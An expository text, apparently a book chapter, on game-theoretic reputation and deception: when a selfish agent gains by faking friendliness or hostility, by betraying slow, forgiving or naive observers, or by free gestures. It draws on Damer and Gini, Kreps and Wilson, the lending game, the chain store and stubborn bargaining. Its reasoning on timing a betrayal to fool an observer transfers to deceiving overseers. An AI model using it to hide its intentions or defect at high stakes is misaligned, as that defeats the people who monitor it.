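Noticing that a friend has changed may take a different amount of time from getting to know a stranger. The closest evidence comes from Damer and Gini's tests against opponents that changed during play. Some drifted a little in every game. Others had a fixed chance after each game of being replaced by a new random opponent, which is more like a betrayal. The filter followed drifting opponents fairly well. Even with fast drift, its predictions were as good as naming the right move out of 16 in 55% of games. It did much worse with sudden replacement, and learned nothing when the chance of replacement was above .05 (an average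 of fewer than 20 games per opponent). On this evidence, a deceiver gains more time by changing abruptly than by changing gradually. But these opponents changed at random, and Damer and Gini didn't test opponents that chose when to change, as a deceiver would.

They do consider it reasonable to cooperate without return for a short time to gain cooperation, as on the first move of tit-for-tat. But they require that a good player not keep cooperating with an opponent that has a history of not doing so.

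The agent usually has to guess k, and this uncertainty makes betrayal less attractive. Suppose δ is .95 and the observer is equally likely to react after 1 round or after 27. A certain delay of 14 rounds, the average of the two, would be just long enough to make betrayal worthwhile. But the agent has to average δ^k over the two cases, which gives .60, too high for betrayal to be worthwhile. The extra rounds gained from a very slow observer come late, so they are discounted too heavily to make up for the risk of exposure after one round.

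### A round with high stakes

Suppose now that the observer reacts in the next round, but that the current round has s times the usual stakes, so every payoff in it is multiplied by s. By defecting, the agent gains 2s now. It then loses 2 in every later round, which is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Betrayal pays if

s > δ/(1 − δ).

At δ = .9, the stakes must be more than 9 times the usual level, and at δ = .95 more than 19 times. A patient agent will therefore behave well through moderately important rounds, and an observer that has seen only those rounds learns little about how the agent will act in a very important one. With other payoffs, the threshold is multiplied by ℓ/g. In the example with the safe move, ℓ/g is 20, so at δ = .9 the stakes must be more than 180 times the usual level.

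High stakes and a slow observer reinforce each other. If the agent starts to defect in the high-stakes round and the observer goes on cooperating for k rounds in all, the condition is

s > (2δ^k − δ)/(1 − δ).

At δ = .9 and k = 5, the delay and a round at 3 times the usual stakes are enough together, but neither would be enough alone. The delay lowers the threshold to 2.8, which the higher stakes then exceed.

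All these conditions assume that the observer sees every move correctly and never trusts the agent again after revising its estimate. They also assume that the agent knows δ and that nobody else hears about the betrayal. If other partners would stop cooperating too, the agent loses more and needs a longer delay or higher stakes. The observer must also be naive, because a suspicious one might expect a betrayal in a high-stakes round and refuse to cooperate.

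Damer and Gini's reciprocator isn't suspicious in this way. It ignores the size of the stakes, as Damer concedes, because attitude is defined as a ratio. When every payoff is multiplied by s, an agent that expects cooperation compares 3s + 3αs with 5s, so it cooperates if α is at least 2/3, whatever the value of s. Each particle therefore predicts the same move at any stakes, and a defection that loses the observer 300 points changes the weights no more than one that loses it 3.

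Suppose an agent cooperates in nine ordinary rounds and defects in a tenth at 10 times the stakes, while the observer cooperates throughout. Without discounting, the agent gets 77 points instead of the 57 it would have got by cooperating every time, and the observer gets 27 instead of 57. The agent has still cooperated in 90% of the rounds, which is the rate the naive observer in the earlier example expected of a friendly agent.

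The obvious remedy is to track how much each player has given up for the other, as well as how often. Damer planned to add "some notion of debt or obligation" to the reciprocator. Damer's dissertation, eight years later, still lists tracking debt among the ideas for future work, this time for a simpler game in which players take turns choosing what each of them receives.

### Moves that look kind and cost nothing

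An agent can also avoid paying for its reputation. Besides free gestures, Damer mentions moves that benefit the agent itself while still appearing cooperative.

A game in which the agent's move adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff shows how much a gesture can achieve when the agent gives up nothing to make it. In this game, only the agent's attitude affects its choice. One move adds .50 to the agent's payoff and .45 to the observer's. The other adds .47 and .15. An indifferent agent prefers the first move because it gets .03 more, and so does any agent with an attitude above −.1. An observer who sees the first move can therefore rule out only attitudes below −.1.

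That still changes its estimate a great deal. The filter's starting guesses average 0, and removing those below −.1 raises the average to about .74. With its bonus, a reciprocator would adopt an attitude of .84 towards an agent that has only served its own interests. The observer has reasoned correctly, but its evidence so far rules out most of the hostile attitudes and none of the very friendly ones.

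The agent can't repeat the trick, because another free gesture of the same kind rules out nothing more. And one small test can undo it. Suppose that in the next game the agent has to give up .03 for the observer to receive .30. If it refuses, the observer can rule out every attitude above .1, and the average falls back to 0. If it agrees, the average rises to about .86. In other words, the agent can keep a very friendly reputation for .03, provided that no later game asks for more. (The real filter's estimates would move less neatly.)

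Free gestures reduce what the agent gives up to build trust, but it still needs an opportunity to profit from that trust. Damer's other method, a selfish move that appears cooperative, lets the agent build trust and profit at the same time. Random games offer many opportunities for such moves because a friendly player might aim for any of several equilibria. An agent could pick the equilibrium that favors it most and still make a move that some friendly player would have made. Doing this every time is risky, though, because always choosing the most profitable equilibrium may not match any of the selection methods the filter includes.

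An observer can defend itself against the crudest form of faked friendliness by looking at the exchange rate, meaning how much the agent gives up for each unit the observer receives, instead of the size of the gift. An agent that gives up .01 so that the observer receives .30 shows only that its attitude is at least 1/30. An observer that counts only what it receives will take the same move as a sign of great affection.

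### What forgiveness changes

The conditions for delay and stakes assumed that the observer never forgives. That is the harshest response available to it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it hurts the observer too, since it gets 1 a round for ever instead of 3. Suppose it forgives after r rounds of defection, and the agent then goes back to cooperating. With a delay of k rounds, betrayal now pays if

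δ^k(2 − δ^r) < 1,

and with an immediate response to a single round at s times the usual stakes, it pays if

s > δ + δ² + … + δ^r.

The table compares permanent defection with three rounds of it.

| δ | Delay needed if the observer never forgives | Delay needed if it forgives after 3 rounds | Stakes needed if it never forgives | Stakes needed if it forgives after 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .80 | 4 rounds | 2 rounds | above 4 | above 1.95 |
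| .90 | 7 rounds | 3 rounds | above 9 | above 2.44 |
| .95 | 14 rounds | 3 rounds | above 19 | above 2.71 |
| .99 | 69 rounds | 3 rounds | above 99 | above 2.94 |

The agent's patience protects an observer that never forgives, because an agent that values the future more has more to lose. Patience makes little difference against an observer that soon forgives, since the agent loses only three rounds of cooperation. If the observer defects for just one round, the agent gains by betraying at every δ below 1, even at ordinary stakes and without any delay, because it gains 2 now, loses 2 in the next round, and can then betray again.

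An observer can forgive more safely if the agent has to regain its trust by cooperating while the observer defects. Suppose regaining trust takes as long as losing it. The agent then gets 5 a round while it defects and loses trust, and 0 a round while it regains trust. That averages 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating throughout, so a very patient agent wouldn't exploit the observer's trust.

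The agent can do better by never losing the observer's trust. Tit-for-two-tats, a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat, defects only after the other player has defected twice in a row. Damer notes that an opponent can exploit this by defecting occasionally. If the observer plays tit-for-two-tats, an agent that defects every other round never triggers retaliation and averages 4 a round, while the observer averages 1.5.

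The same pattern works against the naive observer from the earlier example, because each defection cancels only one cooperative move. If this observer cooperates whenever it thinks the agent is more likely friendly than not, the agent can cooperate twice to earn its trust and then alternate between defecting and cooperating forever. The observer's estimate of the probability that the agent is friendly moves between .69 and .95, so it keeps cooperating. It never notices the pattern because it treats each move as a separate piece of evidence.

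Damer and Gini's reciprocator also forgives readily. Its attitude never drops below 0, so at worst it treats the agent as an indifferent player would, and it becomes kind again as soon as its estimate of the agent's attitude recovers. A slow filter may delay that recovery, just as it delayed the response to the betrayal. An agent facing this reciprocator therefore has reason to cheat rarely, and in the rounds where it gains most from doing so, so that its estimated attitude stays high enough for the reciprocator to remain kind.

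## When the observer knows that friendliness may be faked

So far, the agent has profited from observers that never consider why an indifferent agent might act kindly. An observer that does consider this has to estimate how often indifferent agents imitate friendly ones. In the example with three cooperative moves, the suspicious observer assumed that indifferent agents cooperate 80% of the time. But the right figure depends on how much they gain by imitating, which depends on what the observer concludes from a kind move.

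In many games, the only stable result is that indifferent agents imitate friendly ones with some probability, and a kind move improves the agent's reputation but doesn't prove that it is friendly. If indifferent agents always imitated friendly ones, a kind move would be no evidence of friendliness, and an observer that distrusted the agent before the move would distrust it just as much afterwards. An indifferent agent would then gain nothing from its sacrifice, so it would stop imitating. If indifferent agents never imitated, a single kind move would prove that the agent was friendly. An indifferent agent could then win complete trust with one kind move, so it would start imitating.

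Economists look for such results using sequential equilibrium. In a sequential equilibrium, each player's plan is the best available from every point in the game onwards, given that player's beliefs, and those beliefs follow from the players' plans by Bayes' rule.

### The lending game

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, built a game to test this reasoning on people. A lender (the observer) decides whether to make a loan, and a borrower (the agent) who gets one decides whether to repay it. They play eight rounds. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the payoffs for one version, in which the borrower meets a new lender in each round and every lender knows what happened before:

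| | Lender | Selfish borrower |
|---|---|---|
| **Borrower repays** | 40 | 60 |
| **Borrower defaults** | −100 | 150 |
| **No loan** | 10 | 10 |

A selfish borrower has an attitude of 0, and with these payoffs a borrower would repay a single loan only if its attitude were at least 9/14. Camerer and Weigelt gave some borrowers, here called honest, different payoffs that made them prefer repaying to defaulting. In this version a third of the borrowers were honest, and the lenders knew the proportion but not which borrowers they were.

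If lenders were sure that the borrower was selfish, nobody would lend. The borrower would default in the eighth round, so the eighth lender would refuse. With no later loan to protect, the borrower would also default in the seventh round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, observed that people do seek reputations for being "tough" or "benevolent", and reexamined an argument of this kind after adding a small doubt about a player's payoffs. Here, lenders have that doubt because some borrowers are honest.

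A lender that expects repayment with probability p expects 40p − 100(1 − p) from a loan. That is at least the 10 it gets by refusing if

p ≥ 110/140 = 11/14, or about .79.

Let μ be the borrower's reputation, meaning the probability the lender assigns to the borrower being honest. In the eighth round a selfish borrower always defaults, so the lender lends only if μ is at least 11/14.

In the seventh round, a selfish borrower with a reputation above 11/14 repays for certain. It gets 60 now and 150 in the last round, 210 in all, while defaulting would bring it 150 now and 10 later. Repaying doesn't raise its reputation, which is already high enough to get it a loan in the last round.

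A selfish borrower with a lower reputation can't be certain to repay, because its reputation would stay where it was and the eighth lender would refuse. It can't be certain to default either, because repayment would then prove honesty and be well worth imitating. So it repays with the probability s that raises its reputation to exactly what the eighth lender needs:

μ / (μ + (1 − μ)s) = 11/14.

The denominator is the total chance of repayment, from honest and selfish borrowers together, which is 11/14. The fraction therefore equals μ divided by 11/14. The seventh lender also needs a repayment chance of at least 11/14, so it lends if μ is at least (11/14)², or about .62.

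The eighth lender's behavior has to fit too. A selfish borrower randomizes only if repaying and defaulting are worth the same to it. If the eighth lender lends with probability L after a repayment, that means

60 + 150L + 10(1 − L) = 150 + 10,

which gives L = 9/14, or .64. The lender is willing to randomize because, at a reputation of exactly 11/14, it expects 10 whether it lends or not.

Each earlier round multiplies the required reputation by another 11/14. With n rounds left, counting the current one, a lender will lend if μ is above (11/14)^n. The selfish borrower starts to cheat in the first round where its reputation is below (11/14)^(n−1), the level the next lender will require. The table shows a borrower that starts with a reputation of 1/3 and repays every loan.

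| Round | Reputation before the round | Chance that the lender lends | Chance that a selfish borrower repays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | .33 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | .33 | 100% | 81% |
| 5 | .38 | 64% | 65% |
| 6 | .49 | 64% | 58% |
| 7 | .62 | 64% | 44% |
| 8 | .79 | 64% | 0% |

The first three repayments leave the borrower's reputation unchanged, because honest and selfish borrowers both make them. Repayment becomes evidence of honesty only when selfish borrowers begin to default. A default ends all lending, because honest borrowers never default. If a lender refuses to lend from the fifth round onwards, lending also ends, because the next lender requires a higher reputation and has learned nothing new.

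With a starting reputation of 1/3, a selfish borrower begins to cheat with five rounds left, whether the game has eight rounds or eighty, so the extra rounds in a longer game all come before the cheating starts. The reputation needed for the first loan falls quickly as the game gets longer, from .145 for eight rounds to .008 for twenty. In a twenty-round game, a 1% chance that the borrower is honest is therefore enough to start lending.

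### Why suspicion can help the agent

A selfish borrower expects 370 over the eight rounds: 60 in each of the first three, 150 from defaulting in the fourth, and 10 in each of the last four. Repaying in the fourth round would give it the same total on average. If the lenders knew it was selfish, it would get 80. The eight lenders together expect about 182 instead of 80, and nearly all of the gain goes to the first four lenders.

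Naive lenders leave everyone worse off here than suspicious ones do. A naive lender expects a selfish borrower to act selfishly, so it puts the chance of repayment in the first round at 1/3, expects to lose about 53 by lending, and refuses. The next lender has then learned nothing about the borrower, so it refuses too. Suspicious lenders lend because they expect a selfish borrower to pretend to be honest, at least for a while.

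This reverses the agent's earlier advantage with naive observers, who watched its moves without first having to trust it. If the first naive lender had to lend, a repayment would convince all the others, and the selfish borrower could repay seven loans, default on the eighth and collect 570. So an observer's naivety helps a pretender that gets a chance to act, but may also keep it from getting that chance.

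### A small chance of tit-for-tat

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a selfish agent is always a sacrifice, and if both players know which round is last, reasoning backward from that round rules out cooperation in every round. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, found this disturbing because people in experiments often cooperate at least some of the time. They supposed that the observer assigns a small probability q to the agent being able to play only tit-for-tat. Otherwise, the agent is an ordinary selfish player who can imitate tit-for-tat for as long as it likes.

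Their proof works for a range of payoffs. With the ones used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), scores are easiest to count relative to mutual defection, which gives each player 1 point a round. Mutual cooperation then adds 2 points to each player's score, betraying a cooperator adds 4, and cooperating with a defector subtracts 1.

1. If the agent defects where tit-for-tat would have cooperated, the observer knows that it is an ordinary player. Both then defect to the end, by the usual argument, so the agent gains at most 4 points by dropping its disguise.
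2. The observer can always cooperate until the agent first betrays it and defect from then on. This costs at most 1 point if the agent is an ordinary player, and brings 2 points a round if it really plays tit-for-tat. With n rounds left, the plan is worth at least 2qn − 1. If the observer itself defected in the last round, it must first put up with one round of retaliation, and can still expect at least 2q(n − 1) − 2.
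3. An agent that copies tit-for-tat never falls more than 5 points behind the observer, because it lets the observer betray it only once before it answers. Its own prospects are therefore worth at least 2q(n − 1) − 7.
4. Suppose the observer has just cooperated. If the agent cooperates now, it may lose 1 point in this round, but then has n − 1 rounds left and can expect at least 2q(n − 2) − 7 from them. This beats the 4 points from defecting if 2q(n − 2) − 8 > 4, that is, if n > 6/q + 2.

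At q = .1, the agent therefore always imitates tit-for-tat while more than 62 rounds remain. The observer may still defect occasionally, but it loses points each time, so it can't do so often. Kreps and colleagues show that the total number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit, which depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. Here the limit is about 330, which would leave at least 670 rounds of mutual cooperation in a game of 1,000 rounds and 9,670 in a game of 10,000. If the players also avoid any equilibrium when another would be better for both, neither defects until the last 63 rounds.

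These caps are very loose, as the researchers who proved them acknowledge. In one of their examples, the observer is practically certain that the agent plays tit-for-tat, yet the formula still allows defection in the last ten rounds, when it should occur only in the final one. The result shows that cooperation survives in a long enough game, but it is a poor guide to when cooperation will break down in a short one.

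The agent doesn't need to convince the observer that it is friendly. Both types make the same moves throughout the long cooperative stretch, so the observer learns nothing from them, and at q = .1 it remains 90% sure that the agent is an ordinary selfish player. The observer cooperates because it knows what such a player would lose by being found out.

Kreps and colleagues also consider a case where the observer knows for certain that the agent is an ordinary player, but the agent isn't sure that the observer knows. The agent still imitates tit-for-tat almost to the end, hoping to deceive the observer. The observer plays along because it also does better while the pretence lasts. Both players also keep up the act when the agent knows that the observer knows, but the observer isn't sure that the agent knows this. A show of reciprocity can therefore sustain cooperation without creating any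 false belief about the agent's type. It fails only if the agent's type is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

### Which type is worth imitating

Tit-for-tat works as a disguise because it punishes defection. An agent with an attitude of 1 would cooperate in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma whatever the observer did, so a selfish observer would always defect. Imitating such an agent would be pointless unless the observer were a reciprocator, which would repay the apparent kindness.

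A seemingly natural alternative is a type that enjoys cooperating with a cooperator but doesn't want to be exploited. Kreps and colleagues find that if only one player might be of this type and the other is known to be selfish, both defect throughout. The selfish player will defect in the last round, so even a player of the kind type has no cooperation to enjoy and defects too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, as before. If each player thinks the other might be kind in this way, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but this isn't guaranteed because each cooperates only if it expects the other to.

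No fixed attitude makes a player a reciprocator in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, since the attitude would have to be both above the 2/3 threshold and below the 1/4 one. A player can act as a reciprocator if its attitude changes with its estimate of the other player's attitude, so a selfish agent facing a selfish observer should pretend to be a reciprocator instead of a friend.

### Enemies who behave like friends

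The borrower in the lending game is indifferent to the lender, not hostile. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. Someone becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate, valuable information or useful services. An enemy therefore has reason to do the same until it would gain more by exploiting its reputation than by keeping it.

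Suppose the seventh loan is s times the usual size, with every payoff multiplied by s, and the borrower's reputation is good enough to get it the last loan if it repays this one. A selfish borrower gets 60s + 150 by repaying and 150s + 10 by defaulting, so it defaults if s is above 1.56. An enemy with an attitude of −1 values its own payoff minus the lender's, which is 20 after a repayment, 250 after a default and 0 without a loan. Repaying is therefore worth 20s + 250 to it and defaulting 250s, so it defaults if s is above 1.09. The enemy dislikes benefiting the lender, so a smaller increase in the loan is enough to make it stop faking friendliness.

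Suspicious lenders take this into account. Suppose the large loan comes in the first round, the other seven are the usual size, and the borrower is again either selfish or honest, with a starting reputation of 1/3. Working back from the last round as before shows that a selfish borrower is certain to repay the large loan if it is up to about 2.7 times the usual size. Above about 3.2 times, the borrower would default so often that the lender refuses. A lender would risk a loan of any size only with a borrower whose reputation was already at least 11/14, because the lender would then come out ahead even if every selfish borrower defaulted.

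An enemy that fakes friendliness can't count on waiting for the biggest prize, because the observer may see the same prize and stop trusting it. A lender that refuses a large loan for this reason also refuses it to an honest borrower with the same record.

### How long observers can go on doubting

The lending game has a known end and particular payoffs. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, prove a more general result about one agent that meets a series of observers. Each observer plays once, at the same time as the agent, and knows all earlier play. Economists call the move to which the agent would most like to commit itself the Stackelberg move. If the observers give any positive probability to the agent being a type that always makes this move, a sufficiently patient agent gets nearly as much, in any equilibrium, as if it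 could commit itself.

The reason is that observers can't be surprised forever. Let μ be the initial probability of the committed type, and suppose an observer responds favorably whenever it thinks the chance of the committed move is at least η. An observer that responds badly must therefore have thought the chance was below η. If the agent makes the move anyway, Bayes' rule divides the probability of the committed type by a number smaller than η. After k such rounds the probability has grown to more than μ/η^k. It can't exceed 1, so

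k ≤ ln μ / ln η.

With μ = .01 and η = .75, the agent may have to make the committed move in up to 16 rounds, not necessarily consecutive, when observers doubt that it will. In all other rounds the observers respond as the agent wishes, even if they still think it's probably an imitator. The 16-round limit applies to doubt about the agent's next move, but doubt about its character can last much longer.

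Patience matters because the rounds of disbelief may all come first. Suppose the agent gets 10 in a round of disbelief and 60 in a round when an observer trusts it. Its average discounted payoff is then at least 10 + 50δ^16, which is 19 at δ = .9, 32 at δ = .95 and 53 at δ = .99. Only the last is close to 60. An agent with δ = .9 might do better to abandon the attempt.

The theorem guarantees the agent no more than it would get from a real commitment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an observer that plays only once defects even against a committed cooperator, so the agent gains nothing by building a reputation for cooperating. In this setting, a reputation for kindness helps the agent only if the observer benefits from trusting a kind agent, as a lender does.

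Fudenberg and Levine also warn that the result changes when the players don't move at the same time, because different strategies may then look the same. This happens in the lending game, where a lender that refuses a loan can't learn whether the borrower would have repaid it. In the eight-round game, a starting reputation of .10 is below the .145 required, so the first lender refuses. The borrower then has no chance to improve its reputation by repaying, and all seven later lenders refuse as well.

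Each of these observers considers only its own round, while a single lasting observer might take a risk now to learn something useful later. *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* reports that this difference does not affect reputation building in sequential equilibrium theory, but that lasting observers challenged reputations significantly more in the laboratory.

### What the agent and the observer have to get right

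All these results require the observer to think that the imitated type might exist, whether or not it does. Bayes' rule can multiply a probability of .01 many times over, but it cannot raise a probability of 0. Camerer and Weigelt's players behaved as if lenders added a "homemade" probability of .17 to the announced chance that the borrower preferred to repay. With the payoffs used here, that .17 alone would be enough for lending to start in an eight-round game.

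The agent must also care enough about later rounds. The calculation for the lending game did not discount future payoffs. With a discount factor of δ per round, a selfish borrower sure of another loan repays the seventh only if 60 + 150δ ≥ 150 + 10δ, or δ ≥ 9/14. If δ is lower, it defaults on its first loan, whichever round that comes in, because the most it can gain by waiting, once discounted, is less than what it gives up by repaying.

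The lender can lose badly if it misjudges how patient selfish borrowers are. Suppose it expects them to be patient, when in fact their δ is .5. At a starting reputation of 1/3 it lends in the first round, confident of earning 40, but only the honest third of borrowers repay, and it loses 53 on average. If it instead mistakes patient borrowers for impatient ones, it refuses loans that every borrower would have repaid. Suspicion protects an observer only as far as the observer understands what a pretender wants, how long the pretender will wait, and when the pretender expects the game to end.

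Observers also can't always be sure that a bad move was deliberate. Schmidt extends the lending game by adding a small chance ε that a random choice between the two options replaces a player's decision. For example, a payment may get lost in the mail, and the lender can't tell this from a default. One missed payment then doesn't prove that a borrower is selfish, and a borrower with a good record gets some leniency.

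A selfish borrower can exploit that leniency. At ε = .1, honest borrowers miss 5% of their payments by accident. If a selfish borrower's reputation before the seventh round is above about .988, it can deliberately default and still expect a loan in the eighth, because the lender thinks an accident is more likely than a deliberate default. Schmidt also proves that, outside a special case, a selfish borrower can't be certain to repay before the last round. If it were, lenders would attribute every missed payment to accident, and the borrower could default without harming its reputation. Too many accidents remove the incentive to pretend. When ε is above .291, a selfish borrower never wants to repay in the seventh round, because the last lender is too likely to refuse even a borrower with a good reputation by mistake.

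## When it pays to seem hostile

Seeming friendly helps an agent when the observer repays kindness or plans for it. Other observers give way to hostility, so against them the agent should pretend to be hostile. The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight on.

| | Observer swerves | Observer drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent swerves** | agent 3, observer 3 | agent 1, observer 4 |
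| **Agent drives straight** | agent 4, observer 1 | agent 0, observer 0 |

Each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. If neither can tell who will give way, the natural equilibrium is for each to swerve half the time. Swerving then gives an average of (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and driving straight gives (4 + 0)/2 = 2, so each driver gets 2 on average.

An agent that expects the observer to swerve drives straight if 4 + α > 3 + 3α, or α < 1/2. If it expects the observer to drive straight, it drives straight only if 0 > 1 + 4α, or α < −1/4. An agent with an attitude below −1/4 therefore drives straight whatever it expects the observer to do. An indifferent observer that believes it faces such an agent swerves, because it gets 1 by swerving and 0 by driving straight, and the agent gets 4. A reputation for kindness hurts the agent here. An agent with an attitude above 1/2 always swerves,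 so an indifferent observer that believes it faces one drives straight, and the agent gets 1.

Seeming hostile helps an agent in Chicken because the observer's best reply to the harsh move is to give way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to defection is to defect, so an agent that seems hostile gains nothing from an indifferent observer and loses the cooperation of a reciprocator.

In Chicken, Damer and Gini's reciprocator would swerve for a hostile driver, because its attitude never falls below 0. It would also swerve for a friendly one, because estimating the other driver's attitude at anything above .4 raises its own above 1/2. The agent can therefore get a payoff of 4 against it by faking either attitude and driving straight.

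People may be less accommodating. With the numbers Levine fitted to the ultimatum game, normal and spiteful people, who are 72% of the total, have an attitude below −1/4 towards anyone they believe is spiteful, so they would rather crash than let such a driver win. An agent with a reputation for spite would get 4 against the other 28% and 0 against everyone else, an average of 1.12. Levine didn't test his model on Chicken, so the exact figure means little, but feigned hostility backfires if enough people return it.

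### Earning a bad name

To earn this reputation by its moves, the agent has to crash. Driving straight at someone it expects to swerve shows only that its attitude is below 1/2, which is true of an indifferent agent too. Suppose the observer drives straight for m rounds before it believes the agent is hostile, and swerves from then on. The agent gets 0 for m rounds and 4 a round afterwards, instead of about 2 a round throughout. The reputation is worth the price if

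δ^m > 1/2,

so the agent can afford 6 crashes at δ = .9 and 13 at δ = .95.

After that, the agent never needs to betray anyone. It gains by continuing to act hostile, and it loses nothing by doing so as long as the observer swerves. An agent that fakes friendliness, by contrast, does better than a truly friendly one only by doing something unfriendly.

But the observer can try the same thing, and if both drivers feign hostility and refuse to give way, both get 0. Suppose each driver decides in advance whether to pretend, and an honest driver believes a pretender and swerves. If the other driver pretends with probability p, pretending earns 4(1 − p). Not pretending earns 2(1 − p) + p, because two honest drivers get 2 each and an honest driver gets 1 against a pretender. Pretending is better if p is below 2/3. In the equilibrium where both pretend with probability 2/3, each averages 1.33, and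 they crash 47% of the time. If neither could pretend, each would average 2 and they would crash 25% of the time, so both are worse off when both can bluff, even though either would gain from being the only one who could.

### Claimed hostility in random games

Seeming hostile works unusually well in Chicken. But in their random games with 16 moves, Damer and Gini found that an indifferent player doesn't benefit from claiming to be hostile, even when its opponent believes the claim. A likely reason is that an opponent expecting an attack looks for a move that protects it, and in a random game that is seldom the move the player wanted it to make.

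The exception is Damer's hostile observer, which has an attitude of −1 and so cares only about how far it comes out ahead. An invented game shows how an agent can gain by faking hostility toward it.

| | Observer plays left | Observer plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays up** | agent .40, observer .50 | agent .80, observer .70 |
| **Agent plays down** | agent .35, observer .05 | agent .60, observer .40 |

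An indifferent agent plays up because that gives it a higher payoff in both columns. An observer that knows the agent is indifferent plays left, giving up .20 to make the agent lose .40. An agent with an attitude of −1 would play down, because that improves its payoff relative to the observer's in both columns. The observer would respond to down by playing right, which limits the agent's lead. So if an indifferent agent claims to be hostile and then plays up, it gets .80 instead of .40. The observer gets .70 instead of .50, but does worse by its own spiteful standard because it trails the agent by .10 instead of leading by .10.

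The agent gave up no payoff to make this claim. To show hostility through its moves instead, it would have to play down in some rounds and lose .05 or .20 each time. Damer also found that a genuinely hostile player facing a friendly one scores higher when it has fewer moves to choose from, because it then has fewer ways to sacrifice its own payoff to hurt the other.

### The chain store

A firm that operates in many markets may want a reputation for toughness to keep competitors out. Kreps and Wilson studied this with a game devised by Reinhard Selten. A chain store (the agent) faces a series of rivals (the observers), one in each town. Each rival knows what happened in earlier towns and decides whether to enter the market. If it enters, the chain can give way or fight a price war. In the payoffs below, a is greater than 1, and b is between 0 and 1.

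| | Rival | Ordinary chain | Tough chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rival stays out** | 0 | a | a |
| **Rival enters, chain gives way** | b | 0 | −1 |
| **Rival enters, chain fights** | b − 1 | −1 | 0 |

If the rivals were certain that the chain was ordinary, they would all enter, by the same backward reasoning that leads lenders to refuse every loan to a borrower they know is selfish. Selten called this the chain-store paradox because we would expect a chain to fight early rivals to deter later ones.

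Kreps and Wilson resolve the paradox by supposing that rivals see a small chance that the chain is tough. A rival enters if it puts the chance of a fight below b. Working backwards, as in the lending game, shows that a rival with n towns left, counting its own, stays out if the chain's reputation for toughness is above b^n. In their example, b is 1/2 and the initial reputation is 1/10, which is between b^4 (1/16) and b^3 (1/8). With twenty towns, the first 17 rivals therefore stay out. The 18th, with three towns left, enters, and an ordinary chain fights it with probability 1/3. The ordinary chain expects 17a in all, compared with 0 if rivals knew it was ordinary.

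The chain collects that 17a without fighting a price war. The borrower in the lending game had to repay each loan to keep its reputation, but the chain only has to be willing to fight. No rival enters in the first 17 towns, so rivals learn nothing about the chain and its reputation stays at 1/10. Feigning toughness therefore costs the chain little while it works. But it works only if giving way once would ruin the chain's reputation. If the chain could let one rival in and still deter the next, it would rather give way than fight, and rivals would know that.

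Spite alone does not explain why the tough chain fights. Fighting costs an ordinary chain and its rival 1 each, so even an attitude of −1 would only make the chain indifferent between fighting and giving way. Kreps and Wilson suggest that rivals may be unsure of the chain's costs, or may suspect that it enjoys being tough.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982) studied the same issue in predation, where a firm accepts losses to drive out a competitor. Sceptics argued that predation is costly and unlikely to succeed. Reputation partly overcomes this objection, because a firm can recover its losses in one market by keeping rivals out of others.

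Deterring a rival costs more when the rival also has a reputation to protect. In a second model, Kreps and Wilson let one rival try to enter repeatedly and make the chain unsure about the rival's payoffs too. Both sides may then fight, each hoping the other will give up first, even when it is almost certain at the outset that both will lose money in the short run. They compare this to the game of Chicken.

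### Stubborn bargainers

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, calculate how long such a standoff lasts. The agent and the observer have to divide a pie of size 1, and they demand shares dA and dB that add up to more than 1. The agent is stubborn with probability zA and the observer with probability zB, and a stubborn player never accepts less than its demand. An ordinary player can pretend to be stubborn, or give in and take what the other's demand leaves. Waiting makes the pie worth less to both players because they discount the future, at rates rA and rB.

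An ordinary player won't give in at a moment the other can predict, since the other would simply wait for it. Each instead gives in at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. The agent's rate, λA, follows from the observer's choice:

1. If the observer gives in now, it gets 1 − dA.
2. If it waits for a short time t, it loses about rB(1 − dA)t through delay.
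3. During that time the agent gives in with probability λA·t. The observer then gets dB instead of 1 − dA, a gain of dA + dB − 1.
4. The observer is indifferent if the loss equals the expected gain, so

λA = rB(1 − dA)/(dA + dB − 1).

The observer's rate has the same form with the letters swapped. As time passes without agreement, each player looks more likely to be stubborn. If neither gives in at the start, the agent's reputation for stubbornness reaches certainty after a time of −ln zA/λA, and the observer's after −ln zB/λB. In equilibrium, both reputations must reach certainty at the same time. If the agent's did so first, an ordinary observer would give in at that moment, and the agent would hold out shortly before it to collect the prize. The player whose reputation would take longer to build must therefore give in at the start with some probability. When that player happens not to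 give in, its reputation jumps, and both reputations then reach certainty at the same time.

Suppose both players demand .6 of the pie, each is stubborn with probability .1, and both discount at .1 a month. Each then gives in at a rate of .1 × .4/.2 = .2 a month, and half of these disputes last longer than 1.7 months. Any dispute that lasts 11.5 months is between two stubborn players, who never agree. This happens 1% of the time. An ordinary player expects .40, which is what it would get by giving in at once. An even split at the start would have given each player .50, so mutual pretence leaves each ordinary player .10 worse off.

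The next table changes one number at a time. The payoffs are those of ordinary players.

| Case | Who may give in at the start | Agent gets | Observer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | neither | .40 | .40 |
| Agent is stubborn with probability .2 | observer, 50% | .50 | .40 |
| Observer discounts at .2 a month | observer, 68% | .54 | .40 |
| Agent demands .8 | agent, 68% | .40 | .47 |

A better reputation for stubbornness helps the agent, and so does an impatient observer, but a greedier demand doesn't. A greedier demand leaves less for the observer, who then loses less by waiting, so the agent can give in only slowly without making the observer impatient. The agent's reputation then builds too slowly to match the observer's, and the agent has to back down more often at the start.

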